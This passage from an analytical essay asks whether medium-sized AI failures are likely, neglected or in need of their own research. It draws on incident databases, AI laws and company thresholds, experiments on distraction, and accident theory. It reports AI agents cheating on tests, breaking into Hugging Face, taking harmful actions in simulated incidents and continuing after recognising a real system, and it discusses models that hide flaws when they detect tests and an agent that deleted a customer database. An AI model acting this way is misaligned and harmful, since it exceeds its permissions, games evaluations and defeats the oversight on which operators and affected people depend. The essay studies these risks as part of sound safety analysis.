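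(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was thus about 47 times as likely as a solved one to appear on the board. Most of the agents had already found the answer they needed by cheating. They carried on because they wrongly believed the test also checked how they had found it, and the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

Anthropic blames its test set-up more than its models. It had told the models that they had no internet access when they did, so they took real companies for part of the exercise. This explains some of the runs well, but it is a poor explanation for the four runs of Claude Opus 4.7, in which the model eventually recognised that the system was real and did not stop. In a follow-up, Anthropic put two newer models through a simulated version of the package incident. They took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at rates that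 Anthropic calls concerning. They took these actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is unclear how they would behave in a real one.

The British tests also had faulty instructions, which in some runs led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed. But AISI saw the same behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed. Sometimes the set-up is almost entirely to blame. Bouke describes an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that tried to abandon its task with a command that did not work, and then tried to give up seven more times.

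Bouke's model shows why these arguments are hard to settle. Let a be the chance that an agent tries something outside its limits at a given step, and b the chance that the environment lets it succeed. The chance of an incident at that step is

e = a × b

Incident reports mostly describe attempts that succeeded and rarely count those that failed, so we cannot use them to work out separately how often agents try to misbehave and how often their environments stop them. An agent that tries 2% of the time in an environment that blocks half its attempts causes as many incidents as one that tries 1% of the time in an environment that blocks none. In 19 of the 22 incidents, the agents could reach the internet from a place that was supposed to be closed off. This is strong evidence of careless set-ups, but it does not show that the models were well behaved.

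### What incident databases count

Other kinds of AI failure have a longer record. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, had collected more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), drew on the database to distinguish six mechanisms by which AI harms people.

- **Harm by design:** the developer builds the system to do harm, as with apps that make fake nude images of real people.
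- **Misuse:** a user turns an ordinary system to a harmful purpose, as when state-backed hackers used ChatGPT to write deceptive emails.
- **Attacks on AI systems:** someone tampers with a system or tricks it into ignoring its safeguards.
- **AI failures:** the system makes errors or gives biased results. In Arkansas, software that set hours of home care for disabled people got the calculation wrong for more than 19% of them.
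- **Failures of human oversight:** people who should catch the system's mistakes accept them. In the UK, software flagged 97% of recordings from an English test as suspicious, reviewers confirmed more than half of the accusations, and the government cancelled thousands of visas.
- **Integration harm:** the system works as intended but does not suit its setting, as when Starbucks's scheduling software left staff with unpredictable hours and pay.

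Hoffmann then classified a random sample of 200 incidents and found that AI failures had contributed to 89. In another 48, she could not tell whether someone had built a harmful system or misused an ordinary one. She concludes that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly related to how capable a system is, which fits the many cases in the database that involve simple, single-purpose software. But simple systems have been in use for longer and by more institutions, so they could account for most of the incidents even if capable systems were more dangerous per use. The study also came out before the break-ins of 2026.

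The database is a poor measure of how much harm AI does. Hoffmann notes that it depends on journalists and so contains too many cases that make good stories. An entry can describe one person's bad experience or combine many cases. The monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, finds incidents by scanning news articles and has much the same weakness. If the number of entries doubles in a year, AI may be doing twice as much harm, twice as many people may be using it, or newspapers may have hired more technology reporters.

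Hoffmann's percentages also don't measure how large each incident was. An unwanted box of eggs and thousands of cancelled visas would each count once. Nobody can estimate a tail exponent from such counts, because that requires knowing the deaths or losses in each incident.

Some harms can't be recorded as individual incidents. Several families have sued OpenAI or Character.AI, a company that offers chatbot companions, after relatives killed themselves following long conversations with a chatbot. A database can record each lawsuit, but not the overall effect of chatbots on suicide. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is about 1.2 million people a week. Many of them would have had such thoughts anyway, and a chatbot may have helped some of them.

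The World Health Organization estimates that about 720,000 people die by suicide each year. If chatbots raised that number by 0.1%, they would cause 720 more deaths a year, well inside the medium range. No database would record the lives saved if chatbots lowered it by the same amount. Small frauds can also add up to a large loss. A million thefts of $1,000 total $1 billion, even if none of them makes the news.

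### Has any AI failure reached medium size?

On present evidence, none of the agent incidents in the table has reached medium size. Whether any failure involving older systems has done so depends on how large a role AI must play for it to count as an AI failure.

The best candidate is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered many to repay large sums. It used a self-learning model to help choose whose claims to check. The government has since set aside more than €5 billion for compensation and related costs, which would score about 66. But the model only helped select cases. Officials and harsh laws ruined the families, and the authority could have done the same damage by picking the same people by hand.

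The British visa case may have come close. The National Audit Office, which examines government spending, reported that the testing company had declared about 34,000 test results invalid. If each had cost an innocent person $41,000 in fees and lost earnings, the total would have reached $1.4 billion. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the accused had cheated.

Driver-assistance systems may have passed the threshold for deaths. In 2024 the US road safety regulator linked Tesla's Autopilot to at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers relied on it too much. A count across all manufacturers and years would be higher. But these deaths happened one or two at a time, and a fair assessment would subtract any crashes the systems prevented.

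Military use of AI may have killed many more people. The AI Incident Database includes reports that an Israeli system called Lavender selected targets for air strikes in Gaza that killed many civilians. Israel's military disputes that description. If the reports are accurate, the deaths far exceed the medium threshold, but the system was doing what its users wanted, so it is hard to call this an AI failure.

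In each of these cases, a large institution used an AI system on a great many people, or in situations where a mistake could kill. None of them required AGI, or even a capable chatbot. Someone looking only for agents that escape human control would miss all of them.

### What can so short a record show?

Suppose that AI agents cause medium-sized failures at random, at a steady rate of λ a year. The chance of seeing none in T years is then

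e^(−λT)

where e is about 2.718. This chance falls to 5% when λ is 3/T. Companies have used agents that can work alone for long stretches for only about two years, so a record with no medium-sized failures is just about compatible with a true rate of 1.5 a year. Two clean years would be strong evidence against ten such failures a year, but very weak evidence against one every few years.

Counting smaller incidents provides only limited evidence about the risk of large ones. Suppose 20 agent incidents had each cost at least a million dollars, which is more such incidents than anyone has documented. With a tail exponent of 0.5, each would have about a 2.7% chance of reaching $1.4 billion, and the chance that none did would be 58%. With an exponent of 1, that chance would be almost 99%. A record without a large failure is therefore unsurprising in either case, even though large failures would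 be much more common in the future with an exponent of 0.5. It would take about 110 such incidents, none reaching $1.4 billion, to make an exponent of 0.5 look unlikely.

A steady rate is also a doubtful assumption. Most of the 2026 incidents happened with some safeguards switched off, so agents in ordinary use probably misbehave less often. But there are far more agents in ordinary use than in tests, few people read agents' logs as carefully as Anthropic read its own, and owners keep giving their agents more access. Anthropic found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, 100 million runs would include more than 4,000 bad ones. The rate can't be applied directly to customers, who mostly do not ask for cyberattacks, but it shows how a rare fault can still occur many times.

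Ordinary software has already caused failures of this size. In 2017 attackers hid malicious code called NotPetya in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and the White House estimated the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses to the largest US companies at about $5.4 billion. Like the NotPetya attackers, the agent in AISI's test tried to slip malicious code into software that other people trusted. AISI describes the margin between failure and success in several of its cases as narrow, and says it depended more on alert people than on technical barriers.

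The incidents so far fit both the empty-middle and the full-middle model. Better evidence will come as companies give more capable agents control of payments, hospitals and power grids. If agents then cause larger and larger failures until one costs billions, the full-middle model will look right.

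## Are medium-sized failures neglected?

Someone who calls medium-sized AI failures neglected may mean that too few researchers study them, that too few laws and company policies cover them, or that nobody is ready to respond when one happens. These claims need different evidence. For example, lawmakers can write rules for a disaster that no researcher has described in detail, and a company can follow those rules while hospitals and power companies have no plan for responding.

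### A middle period is not a middle size

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute made an early version of the complaint in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020), arguing that people who worried about AI had split into two camps. "Presentists" cared about AI that already existed or that engineers clearly knew how to build, while "futurists" cared about AI with at least human-level general intelligence. Baum knew of only two earlier publications devoted to the period in between. *Artificial intelligence in strategic context* makes a similar complaint about the neglect of a time when AI might transform societies while remaining mostly under human control.

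Baum hoped that this middle period would give the camps something to agree on, since it might be near enough for presentists and important enough for futurists. He admitted that it might instead be a "dead zone", too uncertain for presentists and too insignificant for futurists. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, the paper does not examine in detail whether medium-term AI matters for its own sake. Baum therefore makes a better case that people overlooked the period than that they should have paid it more attention.

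Much of the AI that counted as medium-term in 2020 has now arrived. Chatbots that write working software still required research breakthroughs then, and hundreds of millions of people use them today. Such systems get plenty of attention, so Baum's complaint that the medium term is neglected is mostly out of date.

A complaint about the size of harm could still be right. Baum himself lists time and impact as separate ways to tell near-term AI from long-term AI, along with feasibility, certainty, capability and urgency. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) also splits the distinction into several dimensions, including how extreme the impacts are. Medium-sized failures can happen in any period. The Dutch benefits scandal involved fairly simple software, while a failed takeover attempt by an AGI may be decades away. People can pay close attention to today's chatbots without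 thinking much about either kind of failure.

Baum's idea of a dead zone applies better to size than to time. For example, a scenario in which AI agents cause a blackout that kills 5,000 people may seem too speculative to someone who investigates biased hiring software, and too small to someone who works on preventing extinction. That is a reason to suspect that these failures are neglected, but only a count of what researchers work on could confirm it.

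### What do researchers write about?

Stix and colleagues produced the most relevant count while defining loss of control. They searched 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies, mostly about where AI might lead, for passages that explained in detail how an AI system could bring about some outcome. They kept 40 passages that fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Only 12 described the outcome concretely enough for them to estimate its cost.

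Eight of the 12 were medium-sized: two disruptions of critical infrastructure, two engineered pandemics, a war, a cyberattack, an economic disruption and a case of AI manipulating people. The other four ended in extinction.

On this count, writers who are specific about loss of control describe medium-sized failures twice as often as extinction, even though the method favoured extinction scenarios. As Stix and colleagues point out, the harm from extinction is easy to estimate because everyone dies, whereas estimating the harm from a blackout requires knowing how many people lose power and for how long. Some of the 28 scenarios they dropped for vagueness were probably medium-sized.

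Yet the same count also supports the charge of neglect. Eight medium-sized failures is only about one for every 16 works, and four of the six kinds appear only once. A port authority that wanted to know what an AI-caused shutdown might look like would have two infrastructure scenarios to learn from. There are even fewer extinction scenarios, but extinction is a single outcome, while medium-sized failures can vary widely.

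The two-to-one ratio is also uncertain. If exactly half of all concrete scenarios in the wider literature were medium-sized, a random sample of 12 would still include eight or more about 19% of the time. Stix and colleagues looked for writing on future AI and on abilities that could undermine human control instead of sampling at random, so their count is weak evidence about research on misuse or ordinary malfunctions. The count also measures what writers imagine, which can differ from what researchers spend their time on, and it gives two paragraphs about a pandemic the same weight as a whole book.

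*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) is a broader review of what researchers work on. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two academic databases for papers that combined AI terms with words such as "safe", "robust" and "align". They added 117 papers found by following references from 11 influential ones, for a total of 2,783. They kept 383 and sorted them by type of risk.

The largest group of papers was about noise and outliers, such as mislabelled or corrupted data that makes a system less accurate. The smallest was about undesirable behaviour, such as agents tampering with their own rewards or resisting correction, and it included the few papers that directly discuss existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is largely a continuation of ordinary safety engineering and reject the idea that it is mainly about extinction, but they still think existential risk deserves study.

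Their evidence shows that extinction does not dominate peer-reviewed research. But the search contributed to that result, since "robust" is common in papers whose authors may never have thought of themselves as working on AI safety. The search also ended on 1 November 2023 and left out most preprints, as well as forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where many people who work on existential risk publish.

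The review is even less informative about medium-sized failures, because the same type of risk can cause failures of very different sizes. Noisy data, for example, can make a program mislabel a holiday photo or misjudge the load on a national power grid. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also excluded papers that were specific to one application and had no wider lessons for AI safety. That was sensible for their purpose, but those may be the papers in which engineers study how AI could fail in a hospital or a power station. So the field could contain a lot of work that prevents medium-sized failures, even if hardly anyone describes it that way.

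Spending might be a better guide to neglect than papers, but the available figures are poor. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the Berlin nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, reports that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. That figure covers only one funder, and the paper gives no matching figure for work on other harms. Alignment funding is also a poor measure of spending on preventing extinction, because a misaligned system could cause a disaster of any size. No public accounts appear to divide AI safety spending by the size of the harm it is meant to prevent.

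### What do laws and company policies cover?

Policy is easier to check, because lawmakers have to say which harms a rule applies to. California's Senate Bill 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, is the clearest example. Its text, which the AI law archive AGORA lists as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will contribute to killing or seriously injuring "more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The amended text of New York's RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, uses the same thresholds.

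The European Commission's voluntary code uses a test of significant impact on the EU market and has no such number. The AI Act sets a much lower bar for reporting serious incidents, which include a single death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

AI companies have tended to set higher thresholds than the American states. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, gave nearly the same figures, though the company completely rewrote that policy in February 2026. Google DeepMind's framework also concerns severe harm, but it defines dangerous levels of capability rather than a number of deaths or dollars.

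The table converts the dollar thresholds to the scale on which extinction scores 100 and the medium range starts at 62.

| Rule or policy | Harm to people | Harm in dollars | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of property damage or loss | 61 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of property damage or loss | 61 |
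| EU code for AI companies | No number | No number | None |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of economic damage | 77 to 81 |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Thousands killed | Hundreds of billions of damage | 77 to 81 |
| Google DeepMind | No number | No number | None |

The claim that medium-sized failures are neglected is weakest in policy. The two state laws start almost exactly where the medium range does. Their dollar threshold is 550,000 times smaller than the $550 trillion that Stix and colleagues assign to extinction, and even OpenAI's threshold is hundreds of times smaller. The idea that policymakers think only about extinction is hard to reconcile with these rules, which all apply to far smaller harms.

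A threshold only marks where a rule begins to apply, however, and SB 53 leaves out many medium-sized failures above its threshold. To count, the incident must involve one of three things:

- a model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
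- a model evades the control of its developer or user.

Suppose a model misreads a sensor at a chemical plant, opens the wrong valve and kills 300 people. The accident would probably fall outside the definition, because the model did not give anyone a weapon or evade anyone's control, and a person who made the same honest mistake would not be guilty of murder. The legislature mentions malfunctions among its reasons for passing the law, yet the definition covers few ordinary software faults. The European definition of a serious incident is better here because it expressly includes malfunctions.

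The law's wording about property also excludes some expensive failures. When the faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of computers in 2024, much of the cost came from cancelled flights and lost business. An AI system that caused a similar outage could cost billions without damaging or destroying property worth that much. A million thefts of $1,000 would reach the threshold only if they counted as a single incident. The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, so it would not cover a small model that is superhuman at biology, or software like the model the Dutch tax authority used.

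The duties are modest. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The plan must describe how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, but the law does not set a maximum acceptable risk. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that five to eight companies currently fall under the law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that California caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a covered company's yearly revenue. New York had planned fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but its amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million and delayed enforcement until January 2027.

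The same duties and fines apply to a risk of killing 51 people and a risk of killing everyone, so the rules don't put medium-sized failures at a disadvantage. If the rules are too weak, they are too weak for both risks. A company can decide for itself which of the two gets most of its effort.

### Is anyone ready to respond?

In California, developers send their reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which also handles earthquakes and wildfires. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also describe in their plans how they would respond to such incidents, and send the agency regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

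These rules help officials learn about a failure but don't set out how to respond to it. The agency has to set up a way to receive the reports, review them, and publish an anonymised summary every year from January 2027. These provisions don't require the agency to rehearse its response to an AI-caused blackout, or hospitals to practise working without their AI systems.

The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that kills or injures someone, and unauthorised access to a model's files that results in death or injury. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 does not seem to fit any of these, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The definition also covers models that deceive their developers to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside tests designed to elicit such behaviour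 and shows that catastrophe has become materially more likely. Lawyers could dispute whether the breach meets that description.

Lack of preparation is the most plausible form of neglect, though it has the least systematic evidence. In the incidents of 2026, people sometimes took days or months just to notice a failure. Stix and colleagues call for wide-reaching emergency response plans that are easy to put into action, which suggests they think good ones are missing. But nobody seems to have surveyed how many governments, hospitals or power companies have a plan for AI failures.

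### Does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

Some critics go further and blame any neglect on people who worry about extinction. *Big bang, low bar*, a discussion of how the public weighs risks, reports that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors were thinking mainly of current harms, but the same complaint could apply to medium-sized failures, since a person who thinks only about extinction neglects both.

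Loi and colleagues at AlgorithmWatch make the argument in more detail. They accept that long-term risks are real, and that work on present and future harms could in theory support each other. But they think the two conflict when people calculate expected value over a vast number of future generations, because even a small chance of extinction then outweighs any harm to people alive today, including violations of their rights. They say the long-term way of thinking is "designed to override the other".

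They also argue that this suits AI companies. A company that worries publicly about superintelligence looks responsible without risking its income, since its profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if AI wipes out humanity. It also avoids awkward questions about how its products affect people now. As an example of the influence behind such ideas, they cite a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy that placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy.

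The point about expected value is correct for people who reason that way. But many people put extinction first for other reasons, such as the danger to people alive today, and their calculations can give smaller disasters considerable weight. The claim about companies is weaker than it was, because OpenAI delayed training runs after the Hugging Face breach. This shows that fear of losing control can be expensive for a company even when a failure is far from causing extinction.

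Loi and colleagues also suggest that longtermists underestimate risks with complicated causes. For example, human rights violations could weaken democracy, which could make countries less able to cooperate and leave them unable to deal with a threat to humanity's survival. They say this path to collapse is about as plausible as misaligned AI, but they admit that showing longtermists have this bias would take more research. At most, their example shows that someone who cares only about extinction may have reasons to care about other harms.

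Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuild the distraction argument as two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment in AI;
- it lets technology executives dominate debates on policy while they call for self-regulation;
- it lets companies steer public discussion towards the future;
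- it leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

The second premise is that if these things happen, they distract people from the harm AI does today.

They find little support for the first premise. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this better than talk of extinction does. Executives have always had influence over policy, and in industries such as tobacco and energy they used it to play down the dangers of their products. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures, the company took the feature offline because of the immediate damage to its reputation. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

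The California example is weaker now, since Newsom later signed SB 53. The deepfake laws remain in the statute book, so the state has acted on both kinds of harm. This fits Swoboda and colleagues' broader view that attention to one risk can increase attention to others.

They also reject the second premise, because the supply of attention and money is not always fixed. They concede that some trade-offs are real. A developer worried about bias might spend time removing offensive material from training data, and a developer worried about extinction might think that a waste. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported.

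That seems a fair judgement of the evidence critics have offered, but it doesn't prove that no distraction happens. Swoboda and colleagues rely on individual laws, company announcements, search trends and the continued funding of AI ethics groups. None of these shows how much more money or attention current harms would have received if nobody had talked about extinction. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. This is a possible conflict of interest, though it doesn't make their reasoning wrong.

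### Testing distraction with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) compared people who had just read about extinction with people who hadn't. They ran three experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 people in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 in the United States.

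Hoes and Gilardi had one group of participants read five headlines and opening passages about existential risk from AI. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style the same, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

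If the distraction argument were right, people who had read about extinction should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did. The table gives the difference between the two groups in points on the rating scale. The last column gives the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect.

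| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| AI can cause existential harm | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
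| Likelihood of immediate harm | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. Seven of the eight differences are positive, and in the first experiment people who read about extinction also became more worried about immediate harm. Only the drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment supports the distraction argument. It narrowly misses statistical significance and did not reappear in the larger third experiment, so it was probably due to chance. In the third experiment, participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it.

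These experiments are good evidence against the claim that frightening headlines make the public forget about bias and job losses. Their main limitation is that participants did not have to choose between harms. They could rate every harm ten out of ten, but a foundation cannot give the same million dollars to two projects, and a researcher who spends a year on deceptive AI cannot spend that year on hospital software. The participants were also members of the public who saw five headlines once, whereas the people who decide what AI safety works on may have read about extinction for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the results leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the agendas of institutions. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less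 visible.

The experiments also compared extinction with harms such as bias and misinformation, and did not treat disasters in between as a separate category. The results don't indicate whether reading about extinction is more likely to make a pandemic that kills a million people seem more real or seem minor.

Testing whether extinction research displaces other work would require two numbers that nobody has measured. Let d be the share of new funding for extinction research that would otherwise have paid for work on medium-sized failures, and let s be the share that prevents medium-sized failures anyway, because the same methods help with both. If F is the amount of new funding, the net change in useful work on medium-sized failures is

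F × (s − d)

Suppose a funder adds $100 million for extinction research. If $20 million of it would otherwise have gone to medium-sized failures, and 30% of the new research also helps with them, work on medium-sized failures gains the equivalent of $10 million. If only 5% of the new research helps, it loses the equivalent of $15 million. These figures could differ between funders, so each side of the argument could be right about some of them.

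Grant records could help estimate d, especially if funders published what they turned down and why. Surveys could also help. Forecasters in the extinction tournament were asked to divide money among AI, nuclear weapons and other dangers. It would be cheap to ask grant-makers to divide an AI safety budget between preventing extinction and preventing disasters that people recover from.

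## Do medium-sized failures need research of their own?

Someone could accept that medium-sized failures are likely and that few people are ready for them, and still think these failures need no research of their own. If whatever makes AGI safe enough to prevent extinction also prevents smaller disasters, money spent on preventing extinction already pays for both.

### Would solving the largest problem solve the rest?

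Methods that prevent existential failures should also prevent medium-sized ones. An off switch that works on an AI system able to overpower humanity should work on one that can only black out a city. If developers learned to give a superhuman system exactly the goals they intended, they could presumably do the same with a weaker one.

Critch and Krueger offer some support for this, writing that many principles for reducing existential risks also apply to global catastrophes, and that most work relevant to existential safety is also relevant to smaller problems. Several of the 29 research directions they examine would clearly help at any scale. One is making AI systems report their confidence accurately, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right nine times out of ten. Another is safe shutdown and handoff, since a program that runs a power grid can cause a blackout if it simply stops.

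But they mostly discuss how safety at a small scale affects safety at a large scale. For example, a technique for making self-driving cars safe gives a false sense of security if it fails on stronger systems. They also think problems such as unfairness and poor accountability, which seldom put anyone in physical danger now, could threaten human survival if AI gained worldwide influence.

The argument from the bridge works only if methods for preventing extinction also prevent medium-sized failures, and some of them won't. Suppose researchers found that they could safely use a superhuman AI by sealing it in a guarded building and having experts check every answer. That might prevent extinction, but it would be useless to ten thousand hospitals that want a cheap, fast program connected to all their equipment, so they would keep using other systems with other faults.

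A better version of the argument is that an AGI that shared people's aims could find software faults, redesign power grids and write emergency plans, so today's research on those problems might look like wasted effort. This is plausible if such an AGI arrives soon. But it couldn't prevent failures that happen before it arrives, and some of its advice would take years to carry out. Even if it designed a perfect power grid, people would still have to replace the old transformers.

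### Faults that alignment would leave

Stix and colleagues argue that pure malfunctions would still occur even if researchers completely solved misalignment. Their example is a fault users found in OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3. When asked what a certain odd string of letters referred to, the model explained the word "distribute". The string was so rare that the model had never learned to use it. The fault did not come from a wrong goal, and nobody had thought to check for such a fault.

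A fault like this is harmless in a chatbot. Stix and colleagues worry about a "state of vulnerability", in which a very capable AI system has, or could get, enough access and resources to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. The trigger could be misalignment or pure malfunction, so even if developers could prove that a system was aligned, they would also have to prove that it would never malfunction for as long as anyone used it. Stix and colleagues conclude that every deployment is then a gamble, because they think such a proof is close to impossible when people usually discover these faults only as they happen.

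How worrying this is depends on the odds, which they do not estimate. If the chance of a disastrous malfunction is p each year, the chance of at least one in T years is

1 − (1 − p)^T

The chance over 50 years is about 39% if p is 1%, but only about 0.5% if p is 0.01%, and many people would accept the lower risk in return for large benefits. Stix and colleagues have shown that alignment can't reduce the risk to zero, but every machine carries some risk. Their argument is also stronger for medium-sized failures than for extinction, because a faulty program doesn't seek out and kill the people who survive its failure.

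Alignment in the usual sense also does little about misuse, since an obedient system obeys terrorists too.

### How failures spread

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however good their parts are. These accidents are likely when the parts interact in ways their operators can't follow and are tightly coupled, so that one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in.

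AI can make both features worse. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) applies Perrow's theory to AI and argues that giving AI a broader role in a system makes the system harder for its operators to understand. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) points out that companies now build many products on the same few models, so damage to one model could affect every product built on it. It also describes a loop in which AI controls the water supply that cools the data centres AI runs on. A fault in the water system could then shut down the computers and everything else that depends on them.

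A simple model shows why safer parts are only half the answer. Suppose each system that fails brings down R others on average. As long as R is below 1, the expected number of failures from one initial fault, counting the first, is

1 / (1 − R)

If each failure directly causes R more on average, an R of 0.5 means that one initial fault leads to about two failures in total, and an R of 0.9 means that it leads to about ten. When R is 0.9, engineers could halve the damage by making initial faults half as common, or by loosening the connections between systems until R fell to 0.8, which cuts the total to five. Once R reaches 1, a single fault may keep spreading until few connected systems still work. Alignment research makes some initial faults rarer, but a hospital can't use it to find out whether its backup generator depends on the same software as the grid.

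Perrow's theory is better at explaining why such accidents happen than at predicting them. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that anyone who applies it to a particular use of AI must first work out how the system's parts interact. The theory's prescriptions can also conflict. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* notes that decentralising a system loosens the coupling but adds complexity, while centralising it does the opposite.

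Some organisations run dangerous systems for long periods with very few accidents, which suggests that Perrow was too pessimistic. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) argues that people and AI in high-risk settings must together work like one of these high-reliability organisations, which investigate near misses as well as known failures. *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (Maas, 2018) explains that this could be difficult because companies that introduce a technology quickly into many sectors, or under pressure from competitors, can upset arrangements that had kept technology under control. A company may also replace its AI model several times a year, which leaves it much less time to learn the model's weaknesses than the operators of a nuclear plant, who have decades.

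### What can repeated tests show?

Small failures have one great advantage for researchers, which is that people can measure how often they happen. Suppose a hospital tests a program that chooses drug doses, and the program has the same chance p of a dangerous error in each test. The chance of seeing no errors in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. As with the record of AI agents, setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

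(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 tests with no errors, the hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If there were one error, the hospital would need about 4,700 tests to support the same claim. To show a rate below one in a million, it would need three million tests with no errors.

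This method fails for an event that can happen only once. Nobody can collect 3,000 cases in which an AI system had the power to take over the world and didn't use it. If people got through one such case, the same equation with n equal to 1 would show only that the chance of disaster had been below 95%, and if they didn't, there would be no second case to study.

It also fails when a system behaves differently in tests. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, lists this as one reason why governments may miss early signs of danger. Suppose a model recognises 99% of its tests and hides a flaw by behaving perfectly in those. Only 30 of the 3,000 tests then measure its real behaviour, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 10%. If it recognises every test, a clean record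 is no evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

Researchers who work on extinction therefore need other kinds of evidence, such as knowledge of how a model reaches its decisions. Medium-sized failures can be tested only in part. Engineers can't cause 3,000 national blackouts to see what happens, but they can test each program thousands of times, simulate the connections between programs and rehearse the response. The tests also have to be independent, so clean records from 3,000 hospitals that run the same model don't count as 3,000 tests.

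### Limiting what an AI system can reach

Stix and colleagues propose three kinds of limit that don't require anyone to know what is wrong inside a system.

- **Deployment context** is the combination of where people use an AI system and what they use it for. An army that has AI copy out old documents takes much less risk than one that has AI choose targets. Stix and colleagues class critical infrastructure, much military work and AI research itself as high-stakes. Before using AI in any setting, they want people to check whether a failure could spread to connected systems.
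- **Affordances** are the means a system has of affecting the world, such as internet access, an email account or the ability to run code. Stix and colleagues would withhold any that the task doesn't require.
- **Permissions** are what a system may do with those means. For example, a program might be able to read a social media site but not post on it. Security engineers call it the principle of least privilege when they grant only the permissions a task needs.

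These limits work equally well whether the cause is misalignment or malfunction. Replit's agent could not have erased a customer's database in 2025 if it had lacked permission to delete live records. Similarly, denying a program control of a chemical plant's valves prevents it from opening the wrong one. Stix and colleagues would also rule out some uses regardless of the benefits, such as giving AI direct control of nuclear weapons.

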